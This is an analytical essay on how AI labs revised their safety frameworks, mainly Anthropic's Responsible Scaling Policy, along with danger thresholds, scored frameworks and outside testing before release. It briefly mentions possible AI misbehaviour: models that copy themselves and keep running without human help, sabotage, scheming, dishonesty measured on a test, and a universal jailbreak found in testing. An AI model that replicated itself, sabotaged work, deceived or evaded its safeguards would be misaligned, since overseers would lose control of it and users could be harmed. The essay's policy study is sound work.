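Version 2.0 also replaced predefined tests with a requirement that Anthropic make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic thought predefined tests could miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early. In principle the new requirement was stricter, since the burden of proof fell on the company, but the company also decided whether it had met that burden. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help would have automatically triggered stronger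 safeguards. Under version 2.0, it would instead prompt more testing and faster preparation. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

In May 2025, version 2.2 made a small change to the text of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could still deploy a model only if it was far enough from the thresholds or had the required ASL-3 safeguards, but those safeguards now had to protect against fewer kinds of attacker. The ASL-3 security standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a foreign state, and Anthropic extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons threat came from many users getting past a model's restrictions, which was more likely than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model.

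That same month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections. Karnofsky writes that some people had believed the standard was meant to stop even technically sophisticated staff with authorised access from stealing a model, a goal he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic may well have been right about the threat, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just when the company had to comply with it.

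In version 3.0 Anthropic removed the promise. Part of it remains as one of three commitments in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will do this "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A highly capable model is defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

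Suppose Anthropic had such a model and a two-month lead, but needed six months to contain the risk. It would pause until its rival caught up, then resume after a month or two with the work unfinished. That is consistent with the argument against pausing unilaterally. But Anthropic did not quantify "significant", and a company level with its nearest rival would never have to stop.

The appendix has two other commitments. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will match them and delay until it can. A single secretive competitor could therefore release Anthropic from this commitment. And if a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so. Karnofsky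 sees these clauses more as a signal of intentions than as a solution to the coordination problem.

Williams and Freund describe the overall change this way. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't have similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do, or if it is clearly ahead. The two policies might have much the same effect if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing. In practice this is very uncertain, and the default in uncertain cases has changed from pausing to carrying on.

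### What Anthropic offered in place of the promise

Anthropic split the old policy in two. A table in version 3.0 lists what the company will do at each capability threshold regardless of its rivals, and separately what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The two lists differ most at the threshold for automated research, where Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly Security Level 4, a standard from the think tank RAND for protecting models from theft by very well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all its critical development work and publish what it finds. It didn't lower any existing safeguard, and it committed to maintaining its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons.

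The main new documents are Risk Reports, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months. They cover all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If it thinks the risk from AI across the industry is high and goes ahead partly because rivals would impose that risk anyway, it must also compare itself with those rivals and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to hold it to its public mission, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

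These disclosure duties resemble the ones ARC Evals had attached to its escape clause. Anthropic even promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. But it can now do so in a routine report, whereas ARC Evals had wanted the company to tell the authorities explicitly that its scaling was no longer safe.

External reviewers would get a version of the Risk Report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise Anthropic's reasoning and its conduct during the review, but they can't delay a model. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not be teams whose revenue and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. This sensible rule might exclude an evaluator whose income comes from selling its services to labs.

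Anthropic has to commission an external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether these conditions are met. Karnofsky concedes that the threshold would ideally have been lower and attributes this partly to lack of time. He also writes that Anthropic had voluntarily begun an external review of its first Risk Report.

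The remaining piece is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments" and grades itself on. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its restrictions) that did at least as well as everyone combined in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had only moderate confidence of meeting this goal by 1 January 2027, but it finished on 6 October 2026. So a company can meet a goal that carries no penalty, at least when doing so loses it few sales.

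By October Anthropic was planning to address the pace of development in its policies again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised a policy framework on the subject in its new Roadmap, on the grounds that rules against deploying dangerous models might also need to address the speed of research.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

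Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and none of the revisions restored the promise. In April it clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit, which it said had always been true. It also clarified the research threshold, because readers couldn't tell whether doubling the rate of progress meant doubling the yearly gains in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic meant the former, which is probably harder to reach, since twice as much research input doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

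Anthropic made the most useful change for outsiders later that month, in version 3.2. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of any Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, so a review no longer depends only on Anthropic's management declaring a model highly capable. However, the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance and cannot order a halt. The May revision mostly redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

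In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic kept its provision for a delay that lasts only as long as its lead. It had added a line saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but that line contains none of the four parts of a binding proposal. In version 3.0 Anthropic had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with its regular-clearance staff. By version 3.4 the promise covered at least 200 employees, with a minimally redacted version for the rest. However, Anthropic now had to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version.

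The delay to Anthropic's next model in November was therefore voluntary, under a policy that no longer promised one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Karnofsky can fairly cite this as evidence that a company doesn't need a prior commitment to stop. It doesn't show what Anthropic would do if stopping meant losing the lead, the case the old promise was made for.

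### The argument that hard commitments distort judgement

Anthropic officially justified the change by arguing against pausing unilaterally. Karnofsky puts more weight on a different reason. He had come to think the old policy was making Anthropic worse at judging its own models.

Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross two severe thresholds within about two years, one for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN-4) and one for dramatic acceleration of AI research (AI R&D-5). People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model crossed either one. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic. He thought that declaring a model had crossed either threshold would badly damage Anthropic and do the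 public little good, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, though.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a promise to pause can discourage a lab from declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the lab loses 10 if it fails to declare a real crossing, counting both harm and later scandal, and loses 8 from the pause if it declares one. If its testers put the probability of a crossing at p, declaring is worthwhile only if 10p is greater than 8, so the lab will keep quiet until it is more than 80% sure. If a declaration only requires the lab to publish a report, at a loss of 1, it should declare once it is more than 10% sure.

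Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, although it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Those safeguards were demanding but achievable, so caution was practical.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold. The timing is weaker evidence of evasion than it seems. AI R&D-4 required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models, and it had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models.

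Karnofsky also argues that the evidence will rarely be clear enough to justify a public alarm. Nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still couldn't show that the danger was high. He calls this the grey zone, in which a company can't prove that its models are safe or convince anyone that they are dangerous. He expects it to last a long time, and thinks a company that paused during it would appear to be raising a false alarm. This is a good objection to ARC Evals' original design, which assumed that a company could recognise when its scaling became unsafe and then persuade governments to act.

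Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked best where the target was ambitious but achievable. It pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons, which took coordinated work across many teams that had other priorities. The results on security were more mixed. Anthropic put a lot of effort into limiting how much data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model, but Karnofsky worries that it neglected duller security work that protects against many threats at once. He thinks the pressure came mostly from everyone knowing that the company's leaders had publicly endorsed the goal, and less from the threat of a pause. That is hard to check, because the old policy always combined the two.

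I find the argument about distorted judgement convincing as a diagnosis, but it doesn't lead only to Karnofsky's remedy.

Making the consequences of a declaration milder encourages a lab to be honest, but it also makes that honesty less useful. In the example, the lab that makes its declaration at 10% then carries on as before, so outsiders learn more but are less protected. The other remedy is to keep the serious consequences and leave the decision to a judge who wouldn't be affected by them. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it writes in version 3.0 that third parties governing all frontier developers should ideally determine which safety arguments are adequate.

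Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay only if Anthropic itself concludes that it has both a highly capable model and a clear lead. Because a delay would be expensive, the company still has a reason to underrate its models, as it did under the old policy, and now also has a reason to underrate its lead.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many of the objections to version 3.0 concerned what Anthropic had led people to believe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that the abandoned commitments included one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In his second post, he wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. Yudkowsky claimed vindication for having called the policy empty in a comment that appears in Mowshowitz's discussion, and a reader there asked for a source showing that Yudkowsky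 had said so in advance.

One critic who replied to Karnofsky reported that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding, and had invited outsiders to hold the company to account. The critic argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only if others did, it could have written that. Others said they had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the if-then structure that was the point of the policy. Some thought the competitive argument undermines itself, because a careful company that matches the pace of a careless one has stopped being careful.

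Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few concrete examples of who had promised what to whom. He accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. He isn't neutral, as he works for the company and is married to its president, but he had more reason than most people to defend the original design.

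Williams and Freund at first sided with the critics, with a "rather negative" reaction, mainly because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the policy in detail. They valued the new reports, especially on internal models, and concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping a commitment Anthropic wouldn't follow. They were also less worried because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. That prediction is fair, but it means that a favorable view of version 3.0 depends on doubting that Anthropic would have followed version 2.2.

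They still criticised Anthropic for setting its own goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to redact. They said it could have committed to minimum spending on its safety goals, or to board approval before deploying models above a certain level, and that other companies might copy the weaker promise without the reports. They also argued that if the problem is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic should have been lobbying harder for rules that would stop everyone. Karnofsky agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies", though some readers of his post complained that he had buried the sentence in a long document. Amodei's proposals for legislation in November, about nine months after the policy changed, partly answered the criticism about lobbying.

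Karnofsky is right that the promise was always revisable and that the outside proposal, from ARC Evals, included an exit from the beginning. Critics who describe the original policy as unconditional are wrong about the text, though Anthropic's first exit was narrower than the one ARC Evals had suggested. But a right to revise a promise doesn't make it meaningless. For more than two years Anthropic presented this one as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so it wasn't naive to rely on it.

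Under the four-part test, Anthropic weakened the outside proposal. It kept the thresholds, the testing and much of the disclosure, but withdrew the commitment to stop by default. ARC Evals had wanted a company to declare openly that what it was doing was no longer safe if it kept going. Since version 3.0, Anthropic can keep going without declaring this, and has to explain itself only in its next Risk Report.

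## Fixed danger thresholds and what the frameworks contain

Anthropic's promise to stop depended on Anthropic recognising when it had to. Several outside researchers tried to remove some of this discretion by asking labs to state in advance, precisely enough for an outsider to check, which abilities or how much risk would oblige them to act. The labs adopted thresholds for abilities, but mostly in words that they interpret themselves. By the end of 2025, none of the twelve developers with a safety framework had adopted a risk limit that combined a probability with a severity.

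### Tripwires and the hardest tests

Karnofsky wrote *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, before he joined Anthropic. In it he tried to work out where danger thresholds should sit. Companies had set most of the existing thresholds and had given little explanation of how they chose them. Three months earlier, his *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), also published by Carnegie, had described the general scheme and suggested that bodies other than companies could use it with their own means of enforcement. The later sketch does not address enforcement, so it covers only the part of a binding proposal that would trigger action.

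Karnofsky put an ability on his list if it could lead to a plausible kind of harm, if the safeguards would be hard to build, if testers could design a concrete test for it, and if it might emerge fairly soon. He also looked for a non-trivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.

Six abilities passed. A model might coach a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, or raise a middling state weapons programme to the level of a well-funded team of top experts in 2023. It might raise a middling state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services, or dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable software vulnerabilities. It might make professional persuasion much cheaper per person persuaded. Finally, it might automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

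He thought some of the six cases were stronger than others. COVID-19 had cost trillions of dollars, so he found it plausible that a biological weapon could do damage on that scale. He thought the case for software vulnerabilities was probably weaker. His main precedent there was the 2017 NotPetya attack, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

The most useful part of the sketch is the "limit eval", the hardest test of a dangerous ability that a lab could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, testers would recruit capable people without relevant expertise, then give the model to some of them and only search engines and textbooks to the rest. Both groups would attempt safe laboratory tasks as difficult as the steps in making a weapon, such as work with a pathogen that doesn't spread between humans.

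Labs then relied mostly on much easier tests, such as questions about chemical and biological weapons. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from dangerous, but a pass shows very little, so these tests would stop being informative just as models became worrying. Karnofsky thought that if a model did well on a limit eval, there would be no practical way left to show that it lacked the dangerous ability. The lab should then assume the model might well have it and act accordingly.

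He criticised the labs' wording for leaving too much open to interpretation, citing OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance". His own tripwires have the same problem to a lesser degree, since four of the six use some form of the word "dramatically". He put illustrative figures in footnotes and invited each company to adjust them to its own risk tolerance. A limit eval would leave much less to argue about, but the lab would still choose the pass mark.

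Other groups worked on the same weakness. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) summarises two papers on making existing thresholds more concrete by defining lesser abilities that would presumably appear before the dangerous one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a plan for an enforceable halt, includes measurable levels of ability, such as a model's capacity to replicate itself, that would trigger a required response. The responses it lists include stopping development.

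### Numbers for acceptable risk

A capability threshold doesn't specify how likely harm is or how much harm is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI proposed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that labs also define risk thresholds, or limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a lab might commit not to release a model if that would raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

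Other dangerous industries have numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries require operators to reduce risks that fall between two such limits as far as is reasonably practicable.

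A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide the risk is acceptable. It also lets the company compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, so that it doesn't guard heavily against one and lightly against the other.

Even so, Koessler and her co-authors advised against using risk thresholds as a strict rule, because they considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable and thought a hard limit would tempt companies to produce low ones. They recommended that labs use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They thought regulators were ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

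Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 people who try to make a biological weapon succeeds, and that society will tolerate at most a 50% increase in that rate, from 0.1% to 0.15%. Under the direct approach, testers would need nearly 80,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the lab instead set its threshold on a safe laboratory task that 20% of novices complete unaided and 40% would complete with a dangerous model, about 80 people per group would be enough. The smaller trial is feasible, but somebody has to decide what a rise from 20% to 40% on the task implies about real attacks, and the estimate of risk depends almost entirely on that decision.

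In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, the French group that grades labs' policies, asked each company to state the most risk it would accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. The company would then pair measurable signs of danger with measurable standards for safeguards. For example, if a model reached a certain test score, the company might have to keep the success rate of jailbreak attempts below 1%, and pause if it couldn't.

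No developer had done this. xAI defined catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither said what probability of such an event it would accept, so no one can use the figures to judge whether a particular release would be within the limit. The labs therefore declined the combined limit, whereas they weakened the tripwire proposal.

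### One numerical threshold and one worded one

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for models that speed up AI research, but they word them very differently. One threshold in OpenAI's April 2025 framework is met when a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold is met when a model has been used to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result.

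A lab that needed ten months for a generational step in 2024 and now needs four would not have crossed OpenAI's threshold, which for that lab would be two months. An outsider who knew the dates could work this out, but OpenAI's staff would still have to judge which improvements are generational, what progress is equivalent and how many months "several" means. Under Google's wording, the same lab would decide for itself whether progressing two and a half times as fast as before is substantial.

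Google's previous version, from February 2025, was easier to apply because it gave "2x" as an example of substantial acceleration and used 2020 to 2024 as the baseline. The newer phrase "historical rates" has no dates, so the baseline can rise as progress speeds up. For example, if the pace of progress was 1 in 2020 to 2024, 1.6 in 2025 and 2.4 in 2026, then progress in 2026 is 2.4 times as fast as the old baseline but only 1.5 times as fast as the year before.

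Google also changed the threshold's wording from a model that "can or has been used" to produce the acceleration to one that has been used to do so. Google can therefore cross the new threshold only after the acceleration has begun, which is late for a warning, whereas it could have crossed the old one beforehand. Zhu points out that Google announced it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Numbers aren't necessarily strict, though. A lab could improve its models at four times the 2024 pace indefinitely without crossing OpenAI's threshold. Until June 2026, xAI would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on a test called MASK. Anyone with access to the model could check that, but a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would have passed. xAI then replaced the figure with general criteria for judging whether each risk was acceptable, "incorporating a margin of security". Outsiders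 could see that the old limit was too lax, but they can't judge the new criteria as easily.

### Softer wording and softer consequences

xAI loosened its framework most noticeably between the draft of February 2025 and the final version that August. In the draft, xAI committed to letting outside testers try to break its safeguards. In the final version, it says only that it may give vetted testers unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also promised in the draft to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the final wording is "we may notify".

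xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. In July, between the two versions, it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds according to an assessment by AI Lab Watch that Stelling and her colleagues cite. xAI broke no final commitment, because the thresholds were only ever in a draft. But the change came shortly after a release that the old wording would have caught, and xAI published no explanation, so it's hard to give the company the benefit of the doubt.

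Google DeepMind made smaller changes of the same kind in September 2025. It had written that it would update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough, through adversarial testing and revised threat models. It now says that it may update them if it considers this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder for outsiders to tell who approved a decision.

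In April 2026, Meta changed its framework's consequence for a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and said so in its changelog. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old text already told staff to reduce the risk to moderate levels, and the new text still forbids external deployment unless Meta has strong evidence that its mitigations work. However, the old default was to withhold a high-risk model, while the new text sets out the conditions for releasing it. In March 2025, Meta had also deleted the words "match or" from the framework's scope without changing the version number, so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the best existing ones.

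OpenAI's April 2025 revision contains a similar exemption in a footnote. If a model falls below the "High" threshold, versions OpenAI makes from it by further training or compression will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Further training can add abilities, so the exemption could matter. It does not appear among the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog.

### Competitor clauses

Other labs had exits similar to Anthropic's for the case where a rival was less careful. Since April 2025, OpenAI has been able to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, a provision it included in its list of changes. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind has been able to consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose when it decides whether to deploy. Meta built its exit into the threshold itself, which applied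 only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so Meta's model didn't cross it if a rival's model could do the same thing.

OpenAI's clause is probably the strictest of these because it requires an actual release, which outsiders can see. Anthropic's second policy needed only a finding that a rival was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI still decides, though, whether the rival's safeguards are comparable.

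There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If people can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a strict filter on another company's model will stop few attackers, since they can switch. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that static thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

The clause causes problems when several companies use it at once. Suppose filters at labs A, B and C stop 99%, 95% and 80% of dangerous requests, and all three models are equally capable. Once C releases its model, A and B can each argue that dropping to 80% would add little risk. If C later improves its filter to 95%, attackers can turn to A or B, and C can cite them as a reason to relax again. Stelling and her colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening. A clause that expired when the rival fixed its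 safeguards would prevent some of it.

### How often the labs test

A danger threshold is useful only if the lab tests the model before the model crosses it. By 2025 Anthropic had extended the limit between tests from its original three months to six, but it still tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute. In February 2026 it dropped the compute trigger and relied on its Risk Reports, which can be six months apart. According to Zhu, Anthropic announced the new schedule without mentioning that it had removed that trigger.

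Whether this matters depends on how fast models improve. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months, so a six-month rule applies first anyway. At a hundredfold a year, a fourfold increase takes less than four months, and effective compute grows tenfold between two reports six months apart. The compute rule was therefore most valuable in the situation that now worries Amodei, where AI speeds up its own development.

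Naver, the South Korean company, had planned to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. In July 2026 it replaced this plan with assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards. Stelling and her colleagues had given Anthropic 100% and Naver 90% for specifying how often they would test, while seven of the twelve developers scored 10% or less. Within eight months of those scores, Anthropic and Naver had both dropped their triggers based on compute or performance.

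### Scoring twelve frameworks

The SaferAI study, published in December 2025, covered one framework from each of the twelve developers. The researchers drew 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others reviewed the results. The study includes a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

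The table shows the results for the five frontier labs. The last row combines the highest score any of the twelve developers achieved on each criterion.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
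| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practices combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that no AI company was expected to meet, so the low totals are less informative than they seem. The last row is more informative because it shows that a company copying the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median.

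The researchers scored documents, not behaviour, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly, while one that breaks its promises can score well. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where companies usually report them. The researchers also gave companies credit for having a threshold without judging whether it was set at the right level. Because they deliberately marked companies down for words like "may", the scores aren't independent evidence that such words are harmful.

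SaferAI also had a stake in the outcome. It based the criteria on an earlier risk framework that some of its staff had written, and it had helped G42 write its safety framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this. Rankings also depend on the method. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

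### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared successive versions of the frameworks, whereas SaferAI mostly examined single versions. The September 2026 study covers 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions from seven developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope or threshold, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what consequence would follow.

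Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Zhu counted commitments that became weaker in one respect and stronger in another as weakened. Without them, the figure drops to 70%.

The 75% doesn't show that the frameworks as a whole got weaker, because it leaves out 173 commitments that the developers added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the weakened share is just under half of all material changes. The 75% is more relevant to someone who had relied on an existing promise, since it describes what happened to promises after companies made them. Zhu also gave every change equal weight, so Meta's change to "Do not release" counts the same as Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six.

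Zhu then checked whether readers could learn of each change from the developer's own account of the revision. xAI never published one, which left eight pairs. The 64% figure for changes that labs left out or mentioned only vaguely comes from these pairs. The share was 70% for weakened commitments and 52% for strengthened ones.

That gap almost disappears, to about 33% versus 30%, if only changes that the developer left out completely are counted. So the labs were hardly more likely to omit a weakening, but they more often named the topic without saying which way the commitment had moved, as Google did when it "sharpened" its thresholds. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive and suggests that changelog writers may simply be keen on the new parts.

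Anthropic's Claude made the first pass through all 710 commitments. Zhu checked 244 individually and accepted the other 466 after spot-checking 45 of them and correcting one. Zhu later re-examined 249 commitments on which repeated runs of the model had disagreed with the existing codes. As a result, the share of changes that developers had completely omitted fell from 53% to 30%, while the broader figure fell only from 67% to 64%.

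The reliability checks also used Claude. Two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had become weaker, but agreement on whether the developer had properly announced it fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The 75% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure or the gap between 70% and 52%. Anthropic's model also judged Anthropic's own revisions, but any bias in the company's favor can't have been strong, because two of those revisions supplied 103 of the 230 weakened commitments. Without Anthropic, the weakened share would be 67%.

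Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would fulfill most of that duty. Anthropic publishes one for most of its revisions, but it didn't for version 3.0, the largest revision.

### The labs' defence

The labs defend loose thresholds by arguing that early ones were badly placed and that the science can't yet support precise numbers. Anthropic dropped its predefined tests in 2024 for similar reasons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and declines to set explicit limits on acceptable risk for them. Cohere leaves out the risk of models acting and copying themselves without human control because it considers the research on this too immature.

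The outside researchers concede much of this. Koessler and colleagues wouldn't let a risk estimate decide a release on its own. Karnofsky thought in 2024 that companies should publish rough thresholds and revise them, because thorough research could take years. Later, at Anthropic, he argued that a threshold with severe consequences distorts a lab's judgement of its own models. In SaferAI's results, even the best practices combined scored only 39% on analysing risks, and Stelling and her colleagues think the necessary methods may not exist yet.

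This is a good answer to the demand for probabilities, as the hypothetical trial with nearly 80,000 people in each group illustrates. Looser wording can also occasionally lead to more caution, as Anthropic's precautionary activation of its ASL-3 safeguards suggests.

But most of the loosening had little to do with probabilities. A company doesn't need better risk science to name the council that approves a release, to keep testing after a fourfold increase in compute, or to write "will" instead of "may". SaferAI found the widest gap between the median developer and the best practices combined in governance, where the median developer scored 20% and the combined practices scored 75%. G42 has a dedicated risk committee and OpenAI has a standing safety advisory group, so AI companies can adopt such governance measures.

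Zhu found that when labs changed their triggers and thresholds, they repeatedly removed a number without supplying another. If the early thresholds had merely been in the wrong place, the labs would sometimes have replaced a bad number with a better one. The revisions do show some signs of correction in both directions, since in April 2026 Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, and Meta added 57.

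A lab could keep a number as a reference point and publicly explain any decision to override it, which is close to what Koessler and her co-authors recommended. Google's "2x" was even less demanding because it was only an example. Removing it made the threshold harder to check but no more accurate.

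## Outside bodies with the power to stop a release

A lab that interprets its own danger thresholds has a conflict of interest. The obvious remedy is an outside judge, but how much of that job outsiders take on can vary widely. They can test a model for a few weeks before release and tell the lab what they found. They can review the lab's own argument that a model is safe and publish their opinion of it. They can work inside the lab as embedded evaluators. Or they can hold a third-party veto, which lets them stop the lab from training, using or releasing a model.

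By late 2026 the leading labs had accepted short tests, published reviews and embedded evaluators, roughly in that order, but not an outside veto on releases. Outsiders had also asked for vetoes less clearly than for access. The signatories of the 2023 open letter wanted outside experts to audit the labs' safety protocols, but didn't say what an auditor could do about a lab that failed. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role* (2024), METR called for evaluators with "formal arrangements and access commitments" to test models before labs scaled them up or deployed them, but did not ask for the power to stop either step. The journalist Shakeel Hashim went further in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). He wrote that no frontier developer "should be the one who gets to decide" whether a model is safe to release, though he didn't say who should.

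### Short tests before release

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. ARC, the non-profit where METR began, did one of the first of these tests and wrote that it could not yet reliably judge whether the released GPT-4 had risky abilities. To do so, it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, which means training the model further to bring out abilities it doesn't show by default.

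By 2025 outside testers were seeing later versions of models than before. OpenAI wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given outside assessors both early versions and final release candidates of its o3 model, which came close to meeting one of ARC's two conditions. The assessors included the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI reported their findings "where possible and relevant", and it decided which findings were relevant. For GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks.

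*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside testing as it stood in December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access that any customer has. Those with more access worked under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and the lab could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Some labs did not name their evaluators. Most tests covered one model at a single point in time, though companies often changed their systems afterwards, and few evaluators looked at how a company made its decisions. The most thorough assessments usually lasted a few weeks.

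In short tests, the British and American institutes still found problems that developers fixed before release. Such testing works when the lab wants to find its flaws and has time to fix them.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 although the UK's AI Security Institute had been unable to test the final configuration properly. The institute rated the model the most capable in the world on individual cyber tasks and found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the jailbreak and that other outside testers had confirmed this.

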